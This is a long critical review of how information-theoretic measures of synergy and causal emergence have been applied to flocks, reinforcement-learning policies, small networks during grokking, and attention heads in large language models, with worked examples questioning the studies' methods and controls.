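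Researchers who study large neural networks often get negative scores and look only at how they change. *Invariance before structure* (2026) does this, with a partial correction for information that pairs of units share. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) divides Ψ by its absolute value at the start of training and treats a higher value as more emergence. But a higher value may not mean more emergence, because Ψ can also rise when the parts have less information in common. For example, if one of the three parts above loses the common bit, Ψ rises from −1 to 0 even though the synergy hasn't changed.

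### Adding the shared information back

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for the repeated subtraction in stages. The first stage restores information that all n parts share. Ψ subtracts it n times instead of once, so they add it back n − 1 times:

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red(all parts).

For the three-part system this gives −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 bit, the correct value. Later stages correct for information that smaller groups share, but this correction requires a redundancy function, so the result then depends on which function is chosen. Sas and colleagues use MMI.

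They repeated the flock simulation with ten birds and 20 runs for each setting:

| Avoidance | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| High | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |

Sas and colleagues also analysed six recordings of ten Japanese sweetfish swimming in a tank, with the centre of the school as V. They expected a positive score because the fish visibly move as a group. Ψ averaged −0.01, and the first correction raised it to 0.98. Δ, the score for downward causation, stayed negative at −1.10. A negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ, although they take it as a sign that there is no downward causation.

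After the full correction, the birds circling in rigid formation had the highest score, so the peak at moderate avoidance, which had seemed to confirm the original theory, disappeared. Sas and colleagues hadn't expected this and want to explore more settings before drawing a firm conclusion.

The formula for the full correction helps to explain this. When the redundancy function is MMI, the added and subtracted terms combine into

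I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − maxᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The corrected score is positive whenever the macro variable predicts its own future better than any single part does. Even ten noisy thermometers in one room would meet this condition, because their average predicts the next average better than any single reading does. The uncorrected Ψ misses real synergy when parts share a lot of information, while the fully corrected version also counts the benefit of averaging out noise.

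The use of MMI also weakens the evidence that the fish interact as equals. Sas and colleagues cite as support their finding that nearly all the redundancy was common to the whole school, with little specific to smaller groups. But MMI ignores the content of information, so the ten particles without springs would show the same pattern.

### Trained control policies

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) applied ΦID to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. They asked whether causal emergence inside the network changes as it learns, and whether this emergence predicts how well the network eventually performs.

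Pigozzi and Levin trained networks in six environments. In the simplest, the network swings a pendulum upright. In others, it lands a spacecraft or controls a walking robot with two or four legs. The most complex is Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They trained two architectures, one with memory and one without, using two learning algorithms in each environment and ten random starts for each combination. They tested each network at 21 points during training, with ten episodes each time, for a total of 6 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 21 × 10 = 50,400 episodes.

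The parts were the 64 numbers in the layer just before the network chooses an action. ΦID is infeasible to compute on 64 parts, so Pigozzi and Levin split them into two groups and averaged the numbers within each. They measured emergence as the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling between these two averages.

"Alignment" in the title means agreement with the reward, rather than with human values, as it usually does in AI safety. A network that earned its reward by doing something harmful could be perfectly aligned in this sense. Pigozzi and Levin summarise how emergence varies over time with a few descriptors, such as its trend and number of peaks, and compress these into two dimensions. They then calculate how closely the direction of the overall change matches the direction associated with higher reward. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

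| Environment | Agreement with reward |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

High scores are easy to get in two dimensions, where two random directions score above 0.7 or below −0.7 half the time. The scores were significantly higher than those from random projections, but not significantly different from those of standard measures such as entropy. The agreement from one step to the next was close to zero in every environment.

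The prediction test is more informative. Pigozzi and Levin trained a model to predict the final reward from the first 20% of training, and compared emergence as a predictor with five standard measures of the same layer: entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension and magnitude. The numbers in the table are counts of environments.

| Comparison | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
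|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence against the best single standard measure | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergence against all five together | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All five plus emergence against all five | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Emergence therefore adds some predictive information in half of the environments, but the five simpler measures alone usually predict better than emergence alone. The list of simpler measures also omits an important one, the reward during the first 20% of training, which is an obvious guide to the final reward and takes no extra effort to record.

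There is less evidence than the number of episodes suggests, because each training run has only one final reward and there are 40 runs per environment. Half of the runs use one learning algorithm and half use another. If one algorithm tends to reach a higher reward and also leaves a recognisable pattern in the layer, a measure could predict success just by identifying the algorithm. Pigozzi and Levin say that their results can't show whether emergence contributes to learning, and they plan to test this by intervening on emergence.

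### What the Gaussian estimate and the two halves leave out

Pigozzi and Levin calculate information as if the numbers in the layer followed a joint normal distribution. For two such variables, mutual information depends only on their correlation, ρ:

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

This makes estimation easy. Network activity is rarely normally distributed, so they first transformed each unit's values to bring them closer to a normal distribution. After this, 28.53% of units still failed a normality test that about 5% would fail by chance.

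The larger problem is that variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. Suppose two units take independent, normally distributed values. At the next step, a third unit is positive if the two had the same sign and negative if they didn't, and its size is random. The three units can all be normally distributed, and no two are correlated. The Gaussian estimate of the information is therefore zero, even though the first two units together determine the sign of the third, which is 1 bit of synergy. This is the exclusive-or gate in continuous form. A Gaussian analysis can detect synergy that comes from adding signals together, but not this kind.

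The estimate can also be too high. Riedl and Rosas call MMI canonical for Gaussian variables, but it agrees with BROJA only when the target is a single number, and here the target is the future of two averages. Suppose these averages never influence each other, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value. Each then provides 1.2 bits about the future and the two together provide 2.4, so the synergy is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 bits under MMI but zero under BROJA. Slow, independent drift could therefore look like emergence under MMI. Such drift probably doesn't explain the changes during training, since emergence and autocorrelation were significantly related in at most 6% of runs in any environment.

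Splitting the layer into two halves discards more information. The method tends to put units with high mutual information in the same half. Two units that always move in opposite directions have high mutual information, so they will often end up together. Their average is constant, so the analysis loses everything they encode. The analysis also can't detect synergy within a half, because it keeps only the two averages. If a harmful action depended on a particular combination of three units out of 64, those units would have little effect on either average.

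## Small neural networks observed during training

A layer of five or ten neurons is small enough for researchers to treat each neuron as a source, instead of averaging the neurons into two halves the way Pigozzi and Levin did. They can then repeat the decomposition as the network learns. If synergy rises before the network gains a new ability, an evaluator could use the rise as a warning. If it rises at the same time or later, she might as well test for the ability directly.

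### How neurons become sources

Researchers usually freeze the network at some point in training, run it on a set of inputs and record each neuron's activation, the number it passes on. If they then choose the correct label as the target, the atoms describe how the neurons encode it. Using the next layer as the target instead covers everything the neurons pass on, whether or not it matters for the task. Except in very small layers, researchers often average the atoms over pairs of neurons.

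Activations are continuous numbers, and the simplest way to get probabilities from them is binning, which means sorting the values into intervals and counting. The width of the intervals can decide the result. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, a and b, and the label is their exclusive-or. One hidden neuron has the activation a + 0.1b and the other has b + 0.1a:

| a | b | First neuron | Second neuron | Label |
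|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

With bins of width 0.5, the first neuron identifies only input a and the second only input b, so they have 1 bit of synergy about the label. With bins of width 0.05, each neuron in the same network identifies both inputs and therefore the label, so they have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy.

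Training can cause the same switch even if the bins stay fixed. If the weights grow tenfold, the first neuron's activations become 0, 1, 10 and 11, and bins of width 0.5 now separate all four. A researcher would record a shift from synergy to redundancy, although the neurons distinguish the same inputs as before.

This problem undermined an influential early study from 2017, in which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby binned activations and reported that networks first fit their data and then compress it. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) explains why their numbers were not estimates of mutual information. An ordinary network is deterministic, and different inputs almost always produce different activations. The mutual information between the inputs and a layer is therefore infinite if the inputs are continuous, and otherwise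 constant throughout training. The binned values changed because they reflected how closely the activations clustered.

One remedy is to add random noise to each activation, so that close values become hard to tell apart. Ehrlich and colleagues instead train networks whose neurons can take only a few values. The bins are then part of the network, and the next layer receives no finer detail than the researcher measures.

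### From shared information to specialised neurons

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, were among the first to follow PID atoms through training. They analysed pairs of neurons in networks that learn to generate data. In a short first phase, the neurons learned redundant information about the target. In the second, they specialised, and each learned more unique information.

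Ehrlich and colleagues went beyond pairs and used all the neurons in a layer as separate sources. They summarised the atoms in one number, representational complexity, which is how many neurons one has to observe together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label:

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(all neurons; label),

where Π(α) is the size of an atom and m(α) is the size of the smallest group of neurons that is enough to obtain it. If single neurons provide everything, C is 1. Under MMI, an exclusive-or gate has C = 2 and an AND gate has C = (1 × 0.311 + 2 × 0.5) / 0.811 = 1.62.

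The number depends on the redundancy function, though. Ehrlich and colleagues use the measure based on shared exclusions, which gives the exclusive-or gate a complexity of only 1.42.

In networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), complexity fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. Gutknecht and colleagues found a similar trend with measures that don't require a redundancy function. In ten training runs of their digit classifier, the degree of vulnerability fell over training in all three layers they compared. The degree of redundancy rose sharply in the first pass through the data and then changed little, except in the last of these layers, where it kept rising.

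These networks became more accurate as information about the label became easier to get from single neurons. The exclusive-or gate shows how this can happen even in a task that depends on synergy. Its inputs have one bit of synergy about the answer, but once a hidden neuron has computed the answer, that neuron alone provides the bit. If several neurons compute it, the bit is redundant.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2022) found a different trend across layers. In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, they used O-information and found mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last.

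### Networks that learn several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022; journal version 2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues asked whether synergy helps a network do different things. They used networks with one or two hidden layers of ten neurons and trained ten networks in each setting, each from a different random start. They measured synergy for pairs of sources, mostly neurons in the same layer, with the next layer as the target. They averaged over pairs and divided by the mutual information, so their results are shares of that information rather than amounts in bits.

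The first tasks were logic gates. Some networks learned to copy the first of two input bits and ignore the second, and others learned exclusive-or. Proca and colleagues trained some of them with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates, presumably because a network can't rely on a neuron that may be off.

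They then removed neurons from the trained networks one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially for exclusive-or. After training with dropout, networks that copied a bit kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, but the exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to the removals.

Proca and colleagues conclude that performance relies on synergistic neurons, but their comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Networks of this type often contain dead neurons, which never activate. A dead neuron adds nothing to any partner, so its synergy under MMI is always zero, and removing it can't hurt performance. Ranking neurons by synergy could therefore partly rank them by whether they ever activate. Removing neurons in order of how much information each provides alone would be a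 useful control.

The second set of experiments used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent stood on a platform with one pit in front of it and another behind, and one of the pits held a reward. The barriers around the agent encoded bits, a wall for 0 and a cardboard box for 1, and the exclusive-or of these bits gave the direction of the reward. When agents went from two bits to three, their synergy rose significantly, although they did not fully master the new task. Their synergy stayed the same when they went to longer platforms with the same two bits, where they learned every task.

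In the third set, networks with a simple form of memory judged which of two signals was stronger. Some tasks used one kind of input, some used another, and some required the network to ignore a distracting signal. Proca and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks, either one after the other or mixed together. When the two tasks used different inputs, networks trained on one after the other partly forgot the first, while networks trained on a mix could do both and had more synergy. When the tasks used the same input, mixing them made little difference to accuracy or synergy.

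The association between synergy and varied tasks therefore appears in two quite different settings. It's less clear that the measured quantity is synergy, because Proca and colleagues used MMI throughout and checked the logic-gate and Animal-AI results with I_min. Both functions give positive synergy for independent bits, as with the two-bit copy. The measured synergy may therefore only reflect that neurons carry more varied information when a network handles two kinds of input. BROJA could distinguish this from actual synergy.

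These experiments also can't show whether synergy rises before a network learns, because Proca and colleagues measured it only at the end of training or of each task. The experiment with longer platforms shows that an agent can learn a new task without any rise in synergy, so an evaluator who waited for a rise would have missed the learning.

### Grokking

Grokking offers a better test of timing. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, often much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) tracked O-information through this change in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*.

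Clauw and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. There are 97² = 9,409 sums, and each network trained on 40% of them. Each network had 250 hidden neurons, which they grouped into ten clusters of neurons with similar activity. They calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters, about a thousand, and used the most negative value as the network's synergy and the most positive as its redundancy. They trained five networks for each setting.

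With a small weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, they describe five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

The network's error on new sums peaked during the second phase, and its accuracy on them rose in the last phase. With a larger weight decay, synergy peaked higher and decoupling followed immediately. In both cases, synergy rose before the network could generalise and fell as it gained that ability.

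Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking. The three settings that produced grokking had such a peak, while four others that didn't had low or rapidly falling synergy. But two of those four are poor comparisons, because they used weight decays of 10 and 50 with a learning rate of 0.03. In the usual implementation of the training algorithm, a decay of 10 shrinks every weight by 30% at each step, and a decay of 50 reverses its sign and halves it. Such networks may be unable to learn anything. A more informative comparison would be with networks that memorise their training sums but never generalise.

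Clauw and colleagues also looked for a causal link by extracting the most synergistic neurons during the emergence phase and training them with all others set to zero. With the larger weight decay, this smaller network grokked sooner than the original. However, in the settings with a clear emergence phase, the remaining neurons did not do much worse when trained without the synergistic ones. They call the findings preliminary and say the prediction needs more models and statistical tests.

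### Does grokking turn redundancy into synergy?

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. They reason that training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, but changing one weight by itself hardly helps if the answer depends on several parts jointly. The network therefore first learns what single parts can provide. It can improve on the joint part of the task only when it happens to reach a coordinated set of weights.

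They would consider the conjecture confirmed if the O-information of the hidden layer changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalising this change in training delays the jump. They would consider it refuted if O-information instead changes smoothly along with training accuracy.

Riedl and Rosas cite the 2024 study by Clauw and colleagues as partial support for the conjecture. Synergy did rise at the expense of redundancy in that study, but before the jump. During the jump, synergy fell and redundancy rose. The study is not quite the proposed test, because it tracks the most extreme combinations of clusters rather than the whole layer, but the change during the jump was the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Riedl and Rosas's condition for refutation is too narrow, because a sharp flip from synergy to redundancy during the jump should count against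 the conjecture as much as a smooth drift.

The argument doesn't show that synergy in the task implies synergy in the network. In addition modulo 97, neither input alone gives any information about the answer, but together they provide log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits, all of it synergy between the inputs. The hidden neurons need not have synergy once the network has solved the task, since many of them could then carry the same parts of the answer.

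A later experiment found a flip in the opposite direction. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers built from a mathematical structure that physicists use to describe chains of quantum particles. One learned to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in images of 6 × 6 pixels, and the other cropland, olive trees and grapevines in satellite data. They calculated the O-information of each classifier's three output scores, one per class.

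For the clothing images, O-information was strongly negative at first and jumped to a positive value after eight or nine sweeps. A sweep is one pass in which training updates the whole model. Pomarico and colleagues identify this jump as grokking. For the satellite data, O-information changed around sweep 46 but stayed negative. The classifier overfitted, with test accuracy between about 28% and 50% depending on the class.

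They interpret positive O-information as a sign of successful learning. A simple calculation speaks against this. Suppose a classifier is always right, the three classes are equally common, and it gives a score of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Each score then has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the three together have 1.585, so

TC = 3 × 0.918 − 1.585 = 1.170

DTC = 1.585 − 0 = 1.585

Ω = 1.170 − 1.585 = −0.415 bits.

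Perfect scores are therefore mostly synergistic. The clothing classifier was far from perfect: it recognised about 90% of new sneakers but fewer than 10% of new bags, which is worse than guessing. The experiment also used the classifier's output scores as the parts, whereas the conjecture concerns hidden neurons. It is weak evidence against Riedl and Rosas, although it does not support them.

### Synergy and generalisation in finished networks

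Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that synergy helps networks to generalise. They consider a function of the input data and some independent noise. If two such functions carry the same total information about the data and noise together, the more synergistic one must have a smaller sum of information about the data alone and information about the noise alone. They argue that having less of either kind of information means less memorisation and less sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

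The experiment used image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers, and the noise was random cropping and flipping of the training photographs. A "teacher" network learned from the altered photographs, and a "student" then tried to predict the teacher's outputs from the originals. The share of the outputs that the student couldn't predict had to depend on the alterations. The larger this share was, the smaller the gap tended to be between performance on training images and on new ones, with a correlation of −0.79.

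But the share measures I(output; alteration | image), which contains unique information as well as synergy. The networks also differed in depth, which could affect both quantities. A network can also have a small gap without being able to do the task. For example, a network could flip a coin for every image and reverse the correct yes-or-no answer whenever the coin lands heads. The answer and the coin would have 1 bit of synergy about the output, and the gap would be zero because the network would be right half the time on both old and new images.

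### Whether the change comes early enough to warn

The grokking study by Clauw and colleagues provides the best evidence that synergy can rise before a new ability appears. Pomarico and colleagues also saw a small peak in O-information one sweep before each classifier's sudden change. For the satellite data, that change led to overfitting, so an evaluator who took the peak as a sign of coming generalisation would have been right about one classifier and wrong about the other.

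Clauw and colleagues scaled synergy in their plots to lie between 0 and 1. If the scale comes from the lowest and highest values in the run, nobody can calculate it until the run is over, so someone monitoring training would have to use the unscaled values, with a threshold chosen from earlier runs.

An early peak can also have a trivial cause. Gutknecht and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct photographs of faces. When its narrowest layer had only 12 to 20 neurons, the degree of vulnerability jumped to about 1 and dropped again within the first pass through the data. They attribute this to a brief period in which the layer carried so little information that it could come from single neurons. Plotting the total information next to any measure of how the neurons share it would help evaluators recognize such peaks.

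An evaluator would also need to know whether synergy gives earlier warning than simpler signals. In the grokking networks, the error on new sums peaked in the same phase as the first rise in synergy, and measuring that error requires no decomposition. O-information has the advantage that an evaluator can calculate it from the hidden neurons without a test for the ability in question. For the same reason, the evaluator can't tell from a peak which ability is coming or whether it is dangerous.

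## Attention heads in large language models

A language model has far too many neurons to treat each one as a source, so researchers who apply PID to these models usually use larger parts as sources, most often attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from them. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

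In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads and experts as the parts of the system. They asked where in a model the parts are most synergistic, and whether the model depends on those places more than on others.

### From head outputs to a ranking

Their method comes from neuroscience. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Andrea Luppi and colleagues decomposed the interactions between brain regions. They associated redundancy mainly with sensory and motor processing, and synergy with complex cognition. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues replaced the brain regions with heads and followed these steps:

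1. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and emotional intelligence.
2. The model wrote 100 tokens in response to each prompt. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, known as its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. This gave one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
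3. For each pair of heads, they used ΦID to decompose the information that the two current norms give about the two next norms. They kept two of the 16 atoms, Syn → Syn as the measure of synergy and Red → Red as the measure of redundancy.
4. They averaged each head's values over all its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

Their methods section prints the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas say that the study used MMI. Rosas worked on both papers.

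The last step makes the score relative. Suppose a model had only three heads:

| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.70 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Head A has the highest score, although its redundancy is about 17 times its synergy. The scores add up to zero in every model, so some heads will be classed as synergistic unless the synergy and redundancy rankings are identical. The ranking can show where synergy is high compared with the rest of the model, but not that synergy exceeds redundancy there.

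### A core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the scores within each layer. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, attention heads scored highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers, and the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite followed the same pattern. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core, after the brain study.

Pythia-1B's developers published snapshots from many points in its training, which makes it possible to test whether the pattern comes from training or from the architecture. The earliest snapshots showed no hump in the middle. The hump appeared gradually and then stabilised. Since the architecture stayed the same throughout, it can't fully explain the pattern.

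Each model's curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that models of different sizes could be compared. This removes all information about how large the effect is, so a model whose layers hardly differ produces as tall a hump as one whose layers differ a great deal.

They also drew each model as a network, with synergy or redundancy as the strength of the link between two heads. The synergy networks had short paths between all heads, while the redundancy networks split into clusters, as in the brain study.

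### Removing the top-ranked heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then damaged the models. In one experiment they switched off heads (or experts, for DeepSeek) in order of score, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the result with five random orders. They measured the change in behaviour with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where p(x) is the original model's probability for next token x and q(x) is the damaged model's. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. They gave both models the text that the original had written, so that one early difference couldn't send the responses in different directions. In all four models they tested, removing the most synergistic parts first changed the predictions more than removing parts at random.

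The other experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, after random noise was added to the weights of the synergistic heads (the 25% with the highest scores), redundant heads, or randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

Riedl and Rosas see this as an example of a general trade-off. Redundant information survives the loss of a part because other parts also carry it, whereas synergistic information can disappear when a single part fails. They conclude that the core is "causally necessary" for abilities that require integration. The experiments show that damage to these heads matters more, but not that synergy is the reason.

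### Training only the top-ranked heads

If the core matters for performance, training it might help more than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. In each training run, they updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each choice.

The experiment compared training the synergistic half, the redundant half and a random half of the attention heads, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own solutions and training reinforces the successful ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference to MATH accuracy. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the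 best results, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half.

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread between runs:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the average accuracies, s is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups, and J is a correction for small samples, which is about 0.90 for two groups of five. A large g means the groups hardly overlap, but the gain can still be small. If s were only 0.2 percentage points, a g of 5.0 would correspond to a gain of about 1.1 points.

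The comparison with random heads is the weaker of the two. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, and the plausible values of g range from about 0 to almost 3. The result would not pass a strict correction for comparing three methods. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also used the same benchmark to select the best of several checkpoints from each reinforcement learning run, which tends to favour a method whose accuracy fluctuates more.

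The null result for supervised training is also not strong evidence that the choice of heads is irrelevant there. With five runs per group, only a g above roughly 1.3 would be significant, so the test could have missed a fairly large advantage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the model can support. But the two kinds of training also used different datasets, so either the training method or the data might explain the contrast. Riedl and Rosas go further and suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning "to unlock", but results from one small model are limited support for such a broad claim.

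### Depth as a rival explanation

The highest-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, so each of these experiments also compares middle layers with other layers. None of the control groups had the same number of heads from each layer as the highest-scoring group. The random heads came from the whole model, and the redundant heads came mainly from the early and late layers.

Damage to the synergistic core is concentrated in certain layers, which could explain part of its effect. Suppose a model has 30 layers with equal numbers of heads, and the most synergistic 25% are all in the middle ten layers. Adding noise to them disturbs about three quarters of the heads in each of those layers, while adding noise to a random 25% disturbs only about a quarter of the heads in every layer. The concentrated damage could be worse even if synergy had no role. But concentration can't be the full explanation,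 because the redundant heads are also concentrated, and damage to them had the least effect.

Middle layers may simply do more important work. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found signs of this without using information decomposition. They gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the rule from what a layer adds to the model's internal state, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the visible word was harder to identify. If these layers turn words into general rules, damaging them should impair the model's mathematics whether or not their heads have synergy.

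As a better control, an evaluator could easily add noise to the higher-scoring half of the heads in each layer, then to the lower-scoring half, and compare the losses. If the higher-scoring half still mattered more, the ranking would contain information that depth alone doesn't provide.

### Independent heads can look synergistic

The ranking might also measure something other than synergy, because MMI assigns synergy to independent parts that each predict only their own future. *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) gives the example of two unconnected bits that each alternate between 0 and 1. MMI gives them 1 bit of synergy about their joint future, the same amount it gives two bits that are redrawn with constant parity.

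The atom in the language-model study is affected even more. For the alternating bits, MMI gives the following values, with the present in the rows and the future in the columns:

| | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Un₁** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Un₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Syn** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The error begins in the top right corner, where MMI counts the two unrelated bits as shared. The atoms must still sum to 2 bits, so the others change to compensate, which leaves 2 bits in Syn → Syn. The pair with constant parity has only 1 bit there, so by this measure two unconnected parts are twice as synergistic as two parts whose behaviour is entirely joint.

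The same calculation works for continuous variables. When two series are independent, Syn → Syn equals twice the information that the less predictable one gives about its own next value, and Red → Red is zero. So a head can score high just because its norm changes slowly and is nearly independent of other heads' norms. A head whose norm rises and falls with many others will have more redundancy and a lower score.

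Liardi and colleagues found something similar with two randomly moving particles joined by a spring. A stronger spring reduced the share of information that MMI counts as synergy, because it made the particles' positions more alike. They suggest that MMI synergy measures how much the parts complement one another more than how strongly they interact. When they instead calculated the share from a starting state with independent positions, a stronger spring increased it over short periods.

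This reading would fit the experiments on language models quite well. If a head carries a steady signal that no other head carries, removing it should do more damage than removing one of several similar heads. The reading would also explain the clusters in the redundancy networks, since heads that resemble the same head tend to resemble each other. The map could be a useful guide to which heads are hard to replace, even if it doesn't show information that exists only jointly.

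The Pythia result is consistent with both readings, because training can change how steady and how similar the norms are. A null model that takes each head's series from a different prompt would help distinguish them. If the middle layers still had the highest scores, the map could be explained without interaction between heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control.

### What norms and pairs leave out

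Even with a better redundancy function, the norm would be a crude measure of what a head does, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. It gives the length of the output but discards the direction, which contains most of the content. Suppose a head outputs one vector for harmless requests and its negative for harmful ones. The norm is the same in both cases, so the head would seem to carry no information about whether a request is harmful, even though its output separates the two perfectly.

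An expert has no output at tokens where the router skips it, so its series may mostly reflect how often the router chose it.

Analyzing heads in pairs also misses synergy among three or more heads, but analyzing larger groups quickly becomes impractical. TinyLlama, a small model, has 704 heads (22 layers of 32). These form about 247,000 pairs and 58 million groups of three.

Averaging also hides strong pairs. If one of those 704 heads had one bit of synergy with a single partner and none with the rest, its average would be 1/703, or about 0.0014 bits. An average over all partners could hide a specialised pair such as the two heads that Baherwani and colleagues found to be jointly necessary for continuing a repeated sequence.

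The target is also a limitation. The atoms describe how well the norms of two heads predict their next norms. They don't describe which token the model chose or whether the answer was right, so the score can't show emergence by Riedl and Rosas's own criterion.

### Attempts by other groups

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the mapping on ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the same norms, pairs and atoms, with MMI, and assumed that values were normally distributed. They subtracted redundancy from synergy directly instead of subtracting ranks, so a positive score means that the synergy atom is larger.

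The middle layers of Qwen3-8B again scored highest, but other models were less tidy:

| Model | Where the synergistic heads were |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad band from early to middle layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alternating with redundant heads across the intermediate layers |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad, noisy region inside the model |

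The feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-8B, measured alone, changed gradually from redundancy to synergy across the layers. Zhang and colleagues count all five models as confirmations because none had its highest scores in the outermost layers. This is a weak requirement, since most layers of a deep model are not outermost. The replication is evidence that a model's outer layers differ from its inner ones, but not that models have a core in a fixed position.

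They also removed heads from Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly in random order, and most slowly when they removed the most redundant heads first. They left out the first and last layers, and so the most extreme positions, but didn't match heads by layer either. Because they used the same redundancy function, their results also can't show whether the scores reflect synergy or independent, steady norms.

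Bouchaffra (2026) tried to go beyond pairs of heads in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. He recorded which tokens each head attended to most in 500 examples from GSM8K, then calculated the interaction information of groups of three heads in the same layer. Every value was negative, which he interprets as redundancy.

The high mutual information between heads may instead be an artifact of the measurement. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215 nats. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples can produce. If each head's recorded pattern is different in every example, two heads will appear to share all their information even if they are unrelated, because each pattern of one head occurs only once, alongside a single pattern of the other.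 The calculation for three heads has the same problem, so it provides no real evidence about redundancy or synergy.

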